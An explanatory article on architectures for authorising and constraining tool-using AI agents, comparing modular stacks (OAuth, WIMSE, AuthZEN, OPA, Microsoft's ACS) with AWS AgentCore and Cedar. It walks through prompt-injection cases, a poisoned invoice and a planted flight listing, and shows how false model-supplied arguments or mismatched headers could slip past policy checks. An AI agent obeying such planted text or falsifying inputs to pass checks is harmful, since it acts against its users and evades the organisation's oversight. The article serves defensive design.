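# Modular and monolithic designs for authorising and constraining AI agents

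## What has to be controlled when an AI agent acts, and what do "modular" and "monolithic" mean here?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools. A tool is any outside program the agent can call, such as a mailbox, a database or a payment service. A tool call is a request for that program to read, change or send something. Agents can find and call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools that developers created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026.

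Language models make mistakes, and an outsider can steer one with a line of text in an email. Organisations that deploy agents therefore put controls outside the model. These controls have to establish whom the agent acts for, decide what it may do, stop what it may not do and record what happened. An organisation can assemble them from separate, replaceable components with standard interfaces, which is usually called a "modular" design, or buy one platform from one supplier that runs every layer, which is usually called "monolithic". Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of the two designs, so the case for either rests on incidents, measurements of individual components, argument and vendors' claims. The terms are also ambiguous, because they conflate how many components there are with who owns them.

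### One tool call and its four parties

An accounts clerk asks an agent to summarise the invoices in a shared inbox. The authority comes from her, since reading that inbox is her job, and she has asked only for a summary. A language model then chooses an action, such as opening the forty newest messages. The program around the model, its runtime, holds the credential, a token that the mail service accepts as proof of access. The mail service, which a different company may well run, receives the request and returns the messages. Surapani and colleagues point out that the user who makes the request, the actor that chooses the action, the runtime that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be distinct.

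In an ordinary business application, the four are much closer together. The clerk logs in and presses a button marked "export invoices", and a programmer has already decided what that button does. With an agent, planning steps, retrieved documents and the output of other agents come between the request and the action.

Suppose one of the invoices contains a line telling the reader to forward the whole folder to an outside address. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. If the model follows the instruction, the runtime attaches its token to the request, and the mail service sends the folder because the token is genuine and the request is well formed. Nobody with authority over the inbox asked for this, but the mail service had no way to check, because the request included proof of the runtime's access and nothing about the clerk's instructions.

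### Five functions that any design must supply

Whoever builds the controls has to supply identity, delegation, policy decision, enforcement and audit, whether those come in five boxes or one.

Identity means establishing who or what is making a request, such as a particular clerk, agent or copy of the runtime. Much of the field's vocabulary still comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. It uses "principal" for the entity that receives authorisations, and calls it "the unit of accountability in a computer system". A principal can be a person, an organisation or a program. If three agents share one key to the mailbox, they count as one principal, and nobody can tell afterwards which of them deleted a folder.

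Delegation carries authority from the clerk to the agent, and on to any further agents. The record of these handovers is the delegation chain. The rule that keeps a chain safe is attenuation, which means that each step may pass on no more authority than it received. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, a proposal from the AI company Kamiwaza, expresses this rule as an intersection of sets. If C₁ to Cₙ are the sets of permissions that the members of the chain hold, the last agent may use only C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ, leaving out any permission that has expired. Suppose the clerk may read and send mail, she lets the agent read, and the agent calls a finance agent that may read and pay. Only "read" is in all three sets, so the finance agent cannot use its permission to pay on this task.

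A policy decision settles whether a given principal may take a given action. The developers' guide *Authentication and authorization in a microservice architecture* expresses this as a function, isAllowed(user, operation, resource). These three inputs are too few for an agent. Surapani and colleagues list seven: the chain of principals, the operation, the target, the arguments of the call, the delegated scope, the time and session, and the provenance, meaning the evidence of where the content behind the request came from. In the inbox case, provenance would reveal the attack. Tallam complains that existing policy engines typically reduce the chain to its most recent caller, so the clerk is dropped before the decision starts. Tallam also wants more possible answers than yes and no, such as "pause", "ask a human" or "go ahead with narrower permissions".

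Enforcement means carrying out that decision at a point the action cannot bypass. Audit means keeping evidence of the action, the decision on it and the authority behind it.

Published lists divide these jobs slightly differently. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) draft *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists identification, authorisation, access delegation and logging, and adds the tracking of data flows. Surapani and colleagues also have five layers, but one of them is prompt injection, which is an attack rather than a job for a component, and they treat the decision as part of enforcement. Keeping decision and enforcement separate is better for comparing designs, because a buyer can get them from different suppliers.

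### Two distinctions that people often blur

Authentication verifies an identity, and authorisation determines what that identity may do. In the inbox attack, every authentication check passed because the runtime and its token were genuine, so stronger login checks would not have helped. Authorisation failed because nobody compared "forward the folder" with what the clerk had delegated.

The other pair is the policy decision point and the policy enforcement point. The decision point returns allow, deny, or one of the richer verdicts. The call has to pass through the enforcement point, which blocks it or lets it through according to that verdict. Either can fail while the other works. If the agent has another route to the tool, a correct decision has no effect. If the decision point is badly informed, it may allow a call it should have denied, and a working enforcement point will let that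 call through.

When a separate service makes the decision, it may fail to respond. James Walker, in a 2024 post for Cerbos, a company that sells authorisation software, advises developers to retry the call and deny the user's request if there is still no answer, which engineers call failing closed. He also lists other drawbacks of the split: extra delay on each check, a new target for attackers, and users locked out whenever the authorisation service goes down. Cerbos profits from separating authorisation, so the admission carries some weight, although the post goes on to recommend Cerbos as the solution.

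Surapani and colleagues find at least six places to put the enforcement point. A developer can put a guard right beside the model, build one into the program that coordinates the agents, or wrap each tool in its own check. The options further from the model are a gateway between agents and the tools they call, a sandbox that limits which files and networks the agent can reach, and the service itself, with its ordinary permissions. A check close to the model can draw on the task and the earlier steps, but it misses calls that take another path. A check close to the resource is hard to get around, but often the only information available there is who holds the credential. In the inbox example, a guard beside the model could detect that forwarding is not part of summarising, while the mail service could refuse to forward anything for this token if someone had removed its permission to send.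 Surapani and colleagues recommend using several of these places together, a judgement based on a review of 89 sources rather than a measured comparison of the placements.

### The older principles behind the controls

Almost all of this is established security engineering. Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles, three of which come up often in arguments about agents.

Least privilege means that every program and user should have only the permissions the job needs. For example, an agent that summarises invoices gets read access to one folder and no permission to send anything. This is difficult to apply because people buy agents for their flexibility, and a developer who cannot foresee which tools a task will need is tempted to grant access to all of them at the start. Booth and colleagues asked the public, as an open question, how to establish least privilege for an agent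 whose actions are not fully predictable at deployment.

Complete mediation means checking every access to every object, with no route around the check. If the agent can reach the mail server from a command line as well as through the gateway, the gateway protects very little. Saltzer and Schroeder are skeptical of reusing the saved result of an earlier check for the same reason. If a gateway stores "allow" for an hour to save time and the clerk leaves the company during that hour, the gateway will keep allowing calls until the hour ends.

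Economy of mechanism means keeping the protective part of a system small and simple enough to inspect line by line. Inspection is necessary because normal users do not try improper access paths, so a mistake that opens one does not show up in normal use. An auditor can read a two-page policy in an afternoon but will never read an entire platform.

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, written for the US Air Force, had already combined the last two ideas in the reference monitor, which checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of what the user may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, always run, and be small enough to analyse and test completely. Anderson's example of failure was a Honeywell computer with the GCOS III operating system. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own memory, but most of the operating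 system ran with that check suspended, even while working on a user's behalf. The operating system could itself be considered the monitor, but it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and testers had already broken into it several times.

An instruction to an agent such as "never send mail outside the company" also fails Anderson's test, because an attacker can persuade the model to ignore it and no analysis can show that the model will always comply. Surapani and colleagues accept that training makes models propose fewer unauthorised actions, and they consider it a useful first filter but not an enforcement point.

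The last of the old ideas comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an episode at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Its compiler had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user asked the compiler for debugging output and named the billing file as the destination. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost. The user had no right to write to that file, and the compiler's permission was meant for another purpose, but the compiler had no way to specify which of its two authorities it was using for which job.

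Tymshare's engineers added a command for switching between the two authorities, but soon found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy's preferred remedy is the capability, an unforgeable reference that both names a file and grants the right to use it. The user would then hand over a capability for the output file, and could only hand over one he already had.

The agent with the poisoned invoice is in the same position as the compiler. It has the clerk's request and the company's token, and the line in the invoice plays the same role as the file name. Surapani and colleagues think the modern version is worse because a model's choices are probabilistic, the authority is spread over people, programs and outside services, and the hostile request looks like ordinary content. In the literature they reviewed, they found no agent framework that applies the capability discipline from end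 to end.

### What makes a design modular

David Parnas gave the classic account of a software module in 1972. In his account, a module uses a stable interface to hide one design decision that is likely to change. Programmers call this information hiding. Parnas also warned that it is "almost always incorrect" to start dividing a system by drawing its flowchart, as quoted in a blog post with the same title as his paper, *On the criteria to be used in decomposing systems into modules* (2016).

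That warning matters for agent controls because identity, delegation, decision, enforcement and audit follow one another like the steps in a flowchart. A vendor can draw them as five separate boxes even if none of them hides a design decision from the others. A better test of modularity is to change one thing and see what else has to change. Suppose a company moves to a different policy language. If only the decision point has to change, it is a module in Parnas's sense. If the gateway, the tokens and the log also have to change, all four are, for practical purposes, one module.

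So far the distinction concerns the number of separable parts, which is also what programmers usually mean by it. *Authentication and authorization in a microservice architecture* defines a monolithic application as one that ships as a single deployable unit, and a microservice application as two or more services. Customers who complain about a monolithic platform, however, usually mean that one company owns every part and can change the interfaces between them whenever it likes.

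Anderson made two separate complaints about the Honeywell system. It was too big to analyse, and because the manufacturer wrote and maintained it, the Air Force could not be certain that nobody had added a hidden way in. A smaller program from the same manufacturer would have resolved only the first complaint.

With two questions there are four combinations.

| | One owner | Several owners |
|---|---|---|
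| **One component** | A company's own agent program, with login, permission checks and log in a single codebase | An open-source program that does all five jobs in one executable, with several companies governing it through a foundation |
| **Several components** | A cloud provider's agent platform, with separate identity, policy, gateway and logging services under one contract | An identity service from one supplier, a gateway from another, an open-source policy engine and the company's own log store, with MCP and OAuth (a standard for granting programs limited access) between them |

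The cloud provider's platform causes most of the confusion. It may be highly modular inside, so that the provider's engineers can rewrite the policy engine without touching the gateway, which is the benefit Parnas had in mind. But the customer can't replace that engine unless the provider publishes the interface and allows other engines. This is a single-vendor platform, in which one supplier runs identity, policy, enforcement and audit as one product. Its opposite is a modular stack, in which separately replaceable components with published interfaces supply those same functions. An open-source program built as a single piece is a less common case. A company that dislikes the project's direction can copy the code and develop its own version, but it can't replace the policy engine and leave the rest as it is.

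The old principles do not favour either the platform or the stack. Economy of mechanism seems to favour fewer parts, since every additional service brings an interface that somebody has to inspect. But Saltzer and Schroeder also recommend separation of privilege, which supports having several owners. Under this principle, a lock needs two keys and different organisations can hold them, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to open it. Either design can fail Anderson's requirement for a small monitor. A large platform fails if the whole platform has to be trusted, and so does a tiny policy engine if four other services must all work correctly for its decisions to take effect.

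Most real arrangements fall between fully modular and fully monolithic. A company might take identity and logging from its cloud provider but run its own policy engine. The labels don't help much in classifying a product. Few vendors call their own product monolithic; they prefer "integrated" or "unified", and quite a few also say "modular". NIST's cybersecurity centre uses both kinds of label together, describing its own output as "modular, open, integrated reference designs". A buyer learns more by asking which of the five functions another supplier could take over, and through which published interface.

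## How does a tool call pass through a stack of separate components?

Surapani and colleagues use a flight booking to check how much of a traveller's permission reaches the payment service. The traveller asks an agent to "book the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday". An orchestrator, the agent that plans the work, hands the booking to a sub-agent with one tool for searching flights and another for taking payment. The sub-agent's delegated scope consists of a purpose, a destination, a date and a maximum of $1,500. It finds a seat at $847 and tries to charge the traveller's stored card.

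The traveller never mentioned $1,500, so something had to turn her sentence into a limit that a computer can compare with a price. Surapani and colleagues find no standard for that conversion. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) calls a request like hers a "mission" and puts its translation into permissions out of scope. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), written by employees of firms that include Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta. A modular stack can enforce the limit once it is set, even if the orchestrator's model guessed the number.

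The example names no products, so the assembly below is only one plausible way to build it.

| Function | Component | Input | Output | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Issuer of workload credentials | Facts about the running sub-agent | A short-lived credential | Another issuer whose credentials the authorisation server accepts |
| Delegation | Authorisation server | The credential, the traveller's approval, the name of the target service | An access token | Another OAuth server, after every agent has registered with it |
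| Enforcement | Gateway in front of the payment tool | The tool call and its token | A query to the policy engine, then the call or a refusal | Another gateway that can send the same query |
| Decision | Policy engine | Who wants to do what, to which resource, in what circumstances | A verdict | Another engine, with new rules if its language differs |
| Audit | Log store | Records from all the other components | A history of the payment | Another store that reads the same event format |

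### An identity for the sub-agent

Programs often identify themselves with an API key, a long secret string that a developer pastes into a configuration file. Kasselman and colleagues call such static keys an "antipattern" for agents. Anyone who copies a key can use it, the key carries no identity, and it is awkward to replace.

They would treat the sub-agent as a workload, a running program that can prove which program it is. An IETF working group is drafting WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments), a set of specifications that gives each workload an identifier unique within a trust domain, roughly the set of systems that rely on one issuer. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a similar, widely deployed scheme. The sub-agent's SPIFFE name might be `spiffe://travel.example/agents/booking`.

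A name alone doesn't prove a sub-agent's identity, so the issuer inspects the sub-agent first. It may check where the sub-agent runs, whether its software is intact and what the hosting platform reports. If the results satisfy local policy, the issuer issues a credential that ties the name to a cryptographic key. The credential expires quickly and renews automatically, so a thief has little time to use a stolen one.

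The sub-agent can then prove that it holds the key through mutual TLS, in which both ends of a connection present certificates. But a separate gateway typically ends the sub-agent's connection and opens a new one, so the payment service receives the gateway's certificate instead of the sub-agent's. WIMSE works around this with a proof token, a short signed message that travels with the request and contains the intended recipient, an expiry time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the identity token. The proof token passes through the gateway intact, but the payment service has to guard against someone recording the message and sending it again.

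Kasselman and colleagues also forbid giving the language model any credentials. The program around the model holds them, so malicious instructions in a web page can't make the model print them. An attack like the one on the clerk's inbox would still work, since it didn't depend on the model having the token.

At the end of this step, the payment service has identified the caller as the booking sub-agent, but it has no information about the traveller, Tokyo or the $1,500.

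### From the traveller's approval to a token

The sub-agent next uses OAuth to get an access token. The traveller's browser opens a page at the authorisation server, where she logs in and approves the access. The server gives the sub-agent a one-time code. The sub-agent exchanges this code for the token, using the workload credential to prove its own identity.

Many access tokens are signed lists of named fields, or claims. With invented values, the claims that Kasselman and colleagues describe would look like this for the payment:

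| Claim | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `client_id` | `booking-agent` | The agent using the token |
| `sub` | `traveller-4471` | The user the agent acts for |
| `aud` | `pay.example` | The service that should accept the token |
| `scope` | `payments:charge` | The permission |

Three extensions of OAuth add precision. The first, resource indicators (RFC 8707), lets the client name the service it intends to call, and the authorisation server writes that name into the token. The payment service can then reject a stolen token meant for the flight search. According to the security chapter of the Model Context Protocol (2026), clients must send the name whether or not the authorisation server supports this extension, and servers must check for it, but the protection depends on that support.

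A scope such as `payments:charge` can't specify a ceiling, a merchant or a date. The rich authorization requests extension (RFC 9396) lets the client include such details in a structured request, such as one for a single payment to an airline of at most 1,500 US dollars. The payment service has to interpret those details the same way as the authorisation server, and Surapani and colleagues point out that the two have no shared vocabulary for this. The standard leaves it to whoever defines the fields to decide, for example, whether the ceiling includes baggage fees.

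After the payment tool accepts a token addressed to itself, it needs to call the company that processes the card. Token exchange (RFC 8693) covers this step. Kasselman and colleagues warn against forwarding the original token, since that spreads a reusable credential across more systems. Instead, the tool should send the token to an authorisation server and get back a new one for the card processor.

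They also recommend transaction tokens, another draft specification, for services made of many small internal parts. An attacker who found the traveller's access token in a crash dump could try to submit a larger payment with it. A transaction token would contain the $847 amount and fail with any other.

### Calling the payment tool through MCP

Suppose the company offers the payment tool through an MCP server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), in the revision of 28 July 2026, classes this server as an OAuth resource server, which means it accepts tokens and can leave the issuing to someone else. The program that runs the sub-agent is the OAuth client. They proceed as follows:

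1. The client calls the payment server without a token. The server refuses with status code 401 and returns the address of a metadata document, usually together with the scope that the call needs.
2. The client reads the document, which lists the authorisation servers responsible for this payment server, and chooses one.
3. The client fetches the chosen server's own metadata, including its issuer name, and records that name.
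4. The client identifies itself. The preferred method is an identifier that doubles as the address of a page where the client publishes its details.
5. The traveller approves the request in her browser, and the authorisation server returns a code and its issuer name.
6. The client compares this name with the one it recorded, character for character. If they match, it trades the code for a token.
7. The client repeats the original call with the token. The payment server checks that the token is valid and addressed to itself.

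Comparing issuer names prevents a client that uses several authorisation servers from sending one server's code to an impostor. However, the client proceeds without this check if a server neither advertises that it returns its issuer name nor returns it. The maintainers expect a later revision to require authorisation servers to return the name.

A token may also lack the permission a call needs, such as when a sub-agent with permission only to ask for quotes tries to charge the card. The server responds with status code 403, the error `insufficient_scope` and the missing scope. The client can then request a token with that scope, which the protocol calls step-up authorisation. The server may choose the required scope based on the call's arguments, so it could require a special permission for payments above $1,000.

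This is a sensible way to start with few permissions, but the permissions only grow. When the client requests the stronger token, it has to request its old scopes along with the new one to avoid losing them. If the token has not expired, a client that charged a card at nine o'clock can therefore still charge cards at half past nine, when it only needs a quote. Least privilege would require the client to lose that permission once it no longer needed it.

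The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, says the revision introduces no fundamentally new authorisation concepts, and that the ones it uses have been familiar in OAuth deployments for years. This mostly helps, because engineers already know their weaknesses, but the protocol also inherits OAuth's limits. Surapani and colleagues note that MCP authorisation covers only the hop from client to server. It therefore doesn't cover the orchestrator's earlier instructions to the sub-agent or the payment tool's later call to the card processor.

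Authorisation is also optional in MCP. A tool that runs as a local program on the agent's machine should skip it and take its credentials from the environment instead. A product that "supports MCP" therefore may not check any tokens.

Replacing the authorisation server takes some work even when it is a separate component. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), clients must register again when the server changes and must not reuse the old server's credentials with the new one.

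### Asking a policy engine

The token establishes that this client may charge cards, but a policy rule determines whether it may charge $847 to this card for this flight. The payment server's developers could write that rule into their own code. In a modular stack, a gateway in front of the server instead holds the call and queries a separate policy engine.

The gateway first has to identify the call. The July revision of the Model Context Protocol requires clients to copy the method and the tool's name into the headers of each web request, so a gateway can read them without opening the message. Tool developers can expose selected arguments in the same way. A sample request in Composio's *The MCP 2026-07-28 Update* has the tool's name in both a header and the body. A gateway that reads only the header could approve a request whose header names a harmless search tool but whose body calls a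 payment tool. The protocol has an error code for headers that do not match the body, so the design depends on a component behind the gateway to compare them.

AuthZEN, a standard from the OpenID Foundation, defines how the gateway puts its question to the engine. Olivier (2026), who co-chairs the working group and is chief product officer at Cerbos, describes a request with four parts. The payment could fill them like this:

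| Part | Payment call |
|---|---|
| Subject | The traveller, with the booking sub-agent acting for her |
| Action | Charge a card |
| Resource | The payment tool |
| Context | $847, an airline as merchant, a ceiling of $1,500, a session three minutes old with no earlier payment |

The engine replies with a decision, true or false. AuthZEN separates refusals from errors, so the engine must not report a denied payment with an HTTP client error code or answer a malformed request with "false". A gateway that fails closed blocks the payment in both cases, but it can show the operator whether to check the policy or the software. Without this distinction, operators could mistake a typo in the gateway's configuration for a strict policy for weeks.

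AuthZEN does not specify a policy language or where the engine gets its facts. In Parnas's terms, the interface hides the choice of engine from the gateway, which makes it one of the cleaner boundaries in the stack. An additional profile adapts it to MCP tools, so that a gateway can check whether this agent, acting for this user, may call this tool with these arguments. Olivier reports that delegated authority and human approval drew the most discussion at two conference sessions on the standard in June 2026, and the group is drafting a separate profile for approvals.

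Open Policy Agent (OPA) is one engine that could sit behind such an interface. As Wu, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, summarise it, OPA evaluates structured input from any kind of application, either as a separate service or inside the application. Policy authors write its rules in a language called Rego. A simplified rule for the payment might be:

```
default allow := false

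allow if {
    input.action == "charge_card"
    input.context.merchant_type == "airline"
    input.context.amount <= input.context.max_amount
}
```

The rule returns false unless all three conditions hold. A charge of $847 passes, but a charge of $1,600 or one with no amount fails.

The rule works only if its inputs can be trusted. Surapani and colleagues warn that such a decision may rest on attributes "produced by the very model it governs". If the sub-agent's model fills in `max_amount`, an attacker who controls the model can set the ceiling. The gateway should take the ceiling from the signed token and the merchant's type from the payment company's records.

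An action can also change after it has been approved. The engine approves $847, the airline raises the fare, and the sub-agent submits $1,320. The new amount is still under the ceiling, but the engine never approved it. Wu and colleagues, who work at a security company, observe that a policy decision may not specify whether it covers the exact action the tool carries out. They propose a grant that works once, only for the exact action approved, and only after another check at the moment of use. In each of 100 test rounds, 32 simultaneous attempts competed to redeem the same grant, and exactly one succeeded. They tested a small prototype of their own, with one type of transfer and a grant store held in memory, and they do not claim it is ready for production.

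### Microsoft's eight interception points

AuthZEN does not specify when an agent's runtime should request a decision or which facts it should collect first. The Agent Control Specification (ACS), an open specification with working code, addresses both questions. Microsoft, its developer, argues that general policy engines have no model of how an agent works through a task, so each team writes its own connecting code. Microsoft has an interest in making this argument, but the argument is consistent with what AuthZEN leaves out.

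ACS defines eight points at which the runtime stops and asks. In the flight booking, the company could use them like this:

| Interception point | When it occurs | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| `agent_startup` | Before the session starts | Does the sub-agent have only its two tools? |
| `input` | After the runtime assembles the request | Does the request fall within the travel policy? |
| `pre_model_call` | Before the model receives its context | Does the context include a passport number that the model doesn't need? |
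| `post_model_call` | After the model responds | Has the model proposed something unrelated to travel? |
| `pre_tool_call` | Before a tool runs | Is $847 within the ceiling? |
| `post_tool_call` | After the tool returns its result | Does a flight listing contain planted instructions? |
| `output` | Before the answer goes out | Does the confirmation show the full card number? |
| `agent_shutdown` | Before the session closes | Is the record of the booking complete? |

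At each intervention point, ACS builds a policy input in a fixed format. For the payment, `intervention_point` would be `pre_tool_call` and `policy_target` would hold the amount, card and merchant. The `snapshot` holds whatever context the runtime supplies, such as the user's role and earlier tool calls. `annotations` holds findings from classifiers and other outside checks, and `tool` holds the payment tool's name, clearance and security labels.

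Microsoft's announcement lists four verdicts. "Allow" lets the action proceed, "warn" lets it proceed with a warning, "deny" blocks it, and "escalate" sends it to someone for approval. Microsoft's later *Agent Control Specification* (ACS) adds "transform", which replaces the material under review with an altered version, such as an answer without the card number. If the policy engine crashes or returns an invalid result, ACS returns "deny" with a reserved reason code. An escalated action is also refused if no approval system is available.

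ACS keeps no state between calls, so the same manifest, snapshot and outside findings give the same verdict. This makes decisions easy to reproduce in an investigation, but a policy cannot take into account an earlier tool call that the runtime left out of the snapshot. ACS only returns the verdict, and the runtime carries it out, so the gateway is still needed for calls from elsewhere in the program.

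Microsoft demonstrates portability with an agent that must not email anyone outside the company. A manifest, a file that ties policies to interception points, attaches one Rego policy to `pre_tool_call` and declares the `send_email` tool. A Python program and a JavaScript program running on Node each load this manifest, submit the same message to an outside address and get "deny".

Both programs in the demonstration load the same compiled core and evaluate the same Rego files, so a different result would have been a bug. The demonstration suggests that a company can move an agent from Python to JavaScript without rewriting its rules, but it doesn't show whether another maker's implementation of the specification would return the same verdicts. The manifest is also in beta, and Microsoft warns that details may change before general release.

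The policy engine can be changed without changing much else. ACS accepts policies written in Rego or Cedar, or a custom connection to the company's own program. Moving from Rego to Cedar would require new rules and a different manifest entry, but the runtime would make the same calls. The custom connection could presumably forward the question to an AuthZEN service.

### Recording the payment

The orchestrator, sub-agent, authorisation server, gateway, policy engine and payment server each hold some of the records of this call. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for following a request through several programs, can link them. The July revision of the Model Context Protocol documents where to put OpenTelemetry's trace identifiers in each request. It also retires the protocol's own logging feature and recommends OpenTelemetry as one of the replacements. If every component copies the trace identifier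 into its records, an investigator can find all the records of the $847 charge with one search.

Kasselman and colleagues require those records to include at least the agent, the user it acted for, the tool, the action, the decision, the time, a number for matching records, any risk assessment that influenced the decision, and any later revocation. The records must also make tampering detectable. The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), a shared format for security events, can then give the fields common names, so that "user" in the gateway's log and "subject" in the engine's log go in the same column. With a common format, a company can replace its log store without rewriting every component that sends it records.

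Privacy protections make this harder. By default, ACS omits tool arguments, prompts and personal data from its telemetry. Its record would show which policy allowed the call to the payment tool, but not the amount, $847. That would be in the payment server's log, and the investigator could match the two records only if both kept the trace identifier. Surapani and colleagues want a fuller record that includes the traveller's original instruction, the inputs and outputs, the rule that matched and the state of the delegation chain at the time of the call. They concede that such a log would be an attractive target for thieves.

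A trace identifier groups records together, but it is poor evidence of authority because any program that handles the call can copy or change it. The signed token is better evidence, though it contains little information.

### What still gets lost

Surapani and colleagues find that in a typical MCP arrangement with OAuth, the token does not carry the human sponsor. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues seems to contradict them, since it puts the user's identifier in `sub`. The difference probably depends on how the agent obtained its token. If the sub-agent requested a token on its own behalf, which OAuth permits, the token identifies only the sub-agent. If the traveller approved the access in her browser, her identifier can reach the payment service, so the sponsor is not always lost. Even then, the token does not record the whole chain, because the usual four claims have room for only one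 user and one agent, which leaves out the orchestrator. A company could add a claim for the orchestrator, but the payment service would have to be built to interpret it.

The components pass along the purpose of the task less reliably. Suppose a planted instruction in a flight listing leads the sub-agent to buy an $847 ticket to Osaka in a stranger's name. The token is genuine, the merchant is an airline and the price is under the ceiling, so the Rego rule above allows the charge. A more detailed rule could check the destination and passenger, but only if someone had turned the traveller's sentence into those fields and the payment service received them. Because the token isn't tied to the task, it also stays valid until it expires if the traveller changes her mind halfway through. Kasselman and colleagues propose that services subscribe to warnings about revoked sessions and disabled users,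 and stop accepting the affected tokens. Surapani and colleagues found no standard way to withdraw permission for one task while the user's session continues.

The stack provides no proof of attenuation. The payment service can't check whether the orchestrator was ever allowed to spend money, or whether it passed on less authority than it held. An authorisation server may issue a narrower token during an exchange, but the payment service has to take that on trust. Surapani and colleagues therefore rate OAuth, SPIFFE and WIMSE as providing no coverage of attenuation. Macaroons and Biscuit tokens do provide it, because each holder can add restrictions and nobody can remove them. The orchestrator could take a token for travel spending, add "at most $1,500, to an airline, by Tuesday" and pass it on. The payment service could then verify each restriction itself, as long as it understood the terms.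 The Agent Identity Protocol applies a similar idea to MCP calls, but Surapani and colleagues rate the evidence for it as somewhere between a concept and a prototype.

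## How does a single-vendor platform do the same job?

A company could run the whole flight booking on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a platform from Amazon Web Services (AWS). AgentCore's runtime would host the orchestrator and the sub-agent. Its identity service would handle their credentials, its gateway would receive the call to the payment tool, and its policy engine would allow or deny the $847 charge. CloudWatch, the AWS monitoring service, would record the decision. AgentCore does the same jobs as the modular stack in roughly the same order, but one supplier builds, connects and operates every part.

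Many companies don't know how many agents they have or where those agents run, so Microsoft's Agent 365 starts by keeping an inventory of them. It also extends Microsoft's existing security products to cover the agents.

### A gateway that refuses by default

An AgentCore customer writes policies, stores them in a policy engine and attaches the engine to a gateway. The agent sends its tool calls to the gateway through MCP, and the gateway blocks any call that no policy permits. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), the feature left preview on 3 March 2026 in thirteen AWS regions.

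In *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, AWS argues that companies should treat the language model as untrusted, and sees problems with two common ways of doing so. A company could fix every step in advance, but the result is an ordinary application with a language model as its interface. It could ask a person to approve each action, but people tire of approving things. AWS prefers an automatic check on each call, outside both the agent and the tools. AWS sells such a check and so has a commercial interest in the argument, though it also follows from Anderson's requirements of 1972.

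The gateway also applies the policies when an agent requests the list of tools. It leaves out any tool that the policies would refuse whatever the arguments, so a sub-agent that may only search for flights isn't shown the payment tool. The shorter list mostly prevents failed calls. A planted instruction could still supply the name of a hidden tool, so the protection comes from the gateway refusing the call. AWS therefore overstates the benefit when it claims that hiding tools eliminates a class of risk because a model can't try to call a tool it hasn't been told about.

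### How permit and forbid combine

Policy authors write the rules in Cedar, a language that AWS developed and made open source in 2023. According to AWS's *Introducing Cedar, an open-source language for access control* (2023), its engineers built a mathematical model of the engine that makes the decisions, proved safety properties of the model and tested the working code against it. Two simplified policies for the payment tool might be:

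```
permit (
    principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
    action == AgentCore::Action::"Payments___charge_card",
    resource
) when { context.input.amount <= 1500 };

forbid (
    principal,
    action == AgentCore::Action::"Payments___charge_card",
    resource
) when { context.input.merchantType != "airline" };
```

The first policy permits charges of up to $1,500 on behalf of a logged-in user. The second forbids charges to any merchant that isn't an airline. Cedar denies a call unless some permit matches it, and a matching forbid overrides every permit, regardless of the order of the policies.

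| Tool call | Does a permit match? | Does a forbid match? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $847 to an airline | Yes | No | Allow |
| $1,600 to an airline | No | No | Deny |
| $847 to a jeweller | Yes | Yes | Deny |
| A flight search | No | No | Deny |

The flight search fails because nobody has written a permit for it, so the booking would stop before it reached the payment.

An extra permit can only widen what an agent may do. An extra forbid can only narrow it, so a security team can add one without reading every permit that other teams have written. Permits and forbids can still combine in unexpected ways. In an example from AWS, one policy permits refunds under $100 for gold customers, and another forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. Together they block every refund to a gold customer.

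Cedar has no loops and keeps no memory of earlier requests, so a tool can analyse a whole set of policies mathematically. AgentCore runs this analysis when someone attaches policies to a gateway, and rejects the change if it finds an error such as a conflict. The analysis can also compare two versions of a policy. Suppose a discount rule excludes limited-edition products, and someone adds a condition so that the exclusion applies only to orders above 200 units. Cedar's analysis tool labels the new version "more permissive" despite the extra condition, because an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets a discount that the old rule refused.

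Analysing the rules can't establish whether the facts in a request are true. The company wrote the $1,500 ceiling into the policies above, so an attacker who controls the model can't raise it. That ceiling applies to every trip, and a ceiling specific to this traveller's trip would have to arrive in her token. But the model fills in `merchantType`, and it could enter "airline" for a payment to a stranger. AWS distinguishes between claims in a signed token, which the model can't change, and tool arguments, which the model supplies. Yet one of its sample policies forbids refunds more than 90 days after an order and takes the order date from the arguments. An agent can get past that policy by giving a false date, unless the refund service looks up the real one.

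### Policies from plain English

An administrator can also write "let the booking agent pay airlines up to $1,500" and have a language model translate the sentence into Cedar. AgentCore first compares the draft with a list of tools and fields generated from the MCP tool descriptions, which catches references to tools or fields that don't exist. It then converts each policy into a formula and looks for policies that allow everything, allow nothing or contain impossible conditions. AWS gives the example of a refund rule that requires a customer to be gold and platinum at once, because its author wrote "and" instead of "or". The model uses any errors to revise its draft.

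These checks catch nonsensical rules, but not a reasonable rule that differs from what the administrator wanted. If the model writes 15,000 instead of 1,500, the draft passes both stages. AWS reports that the process significantly improves accuracy, but gives no figures.

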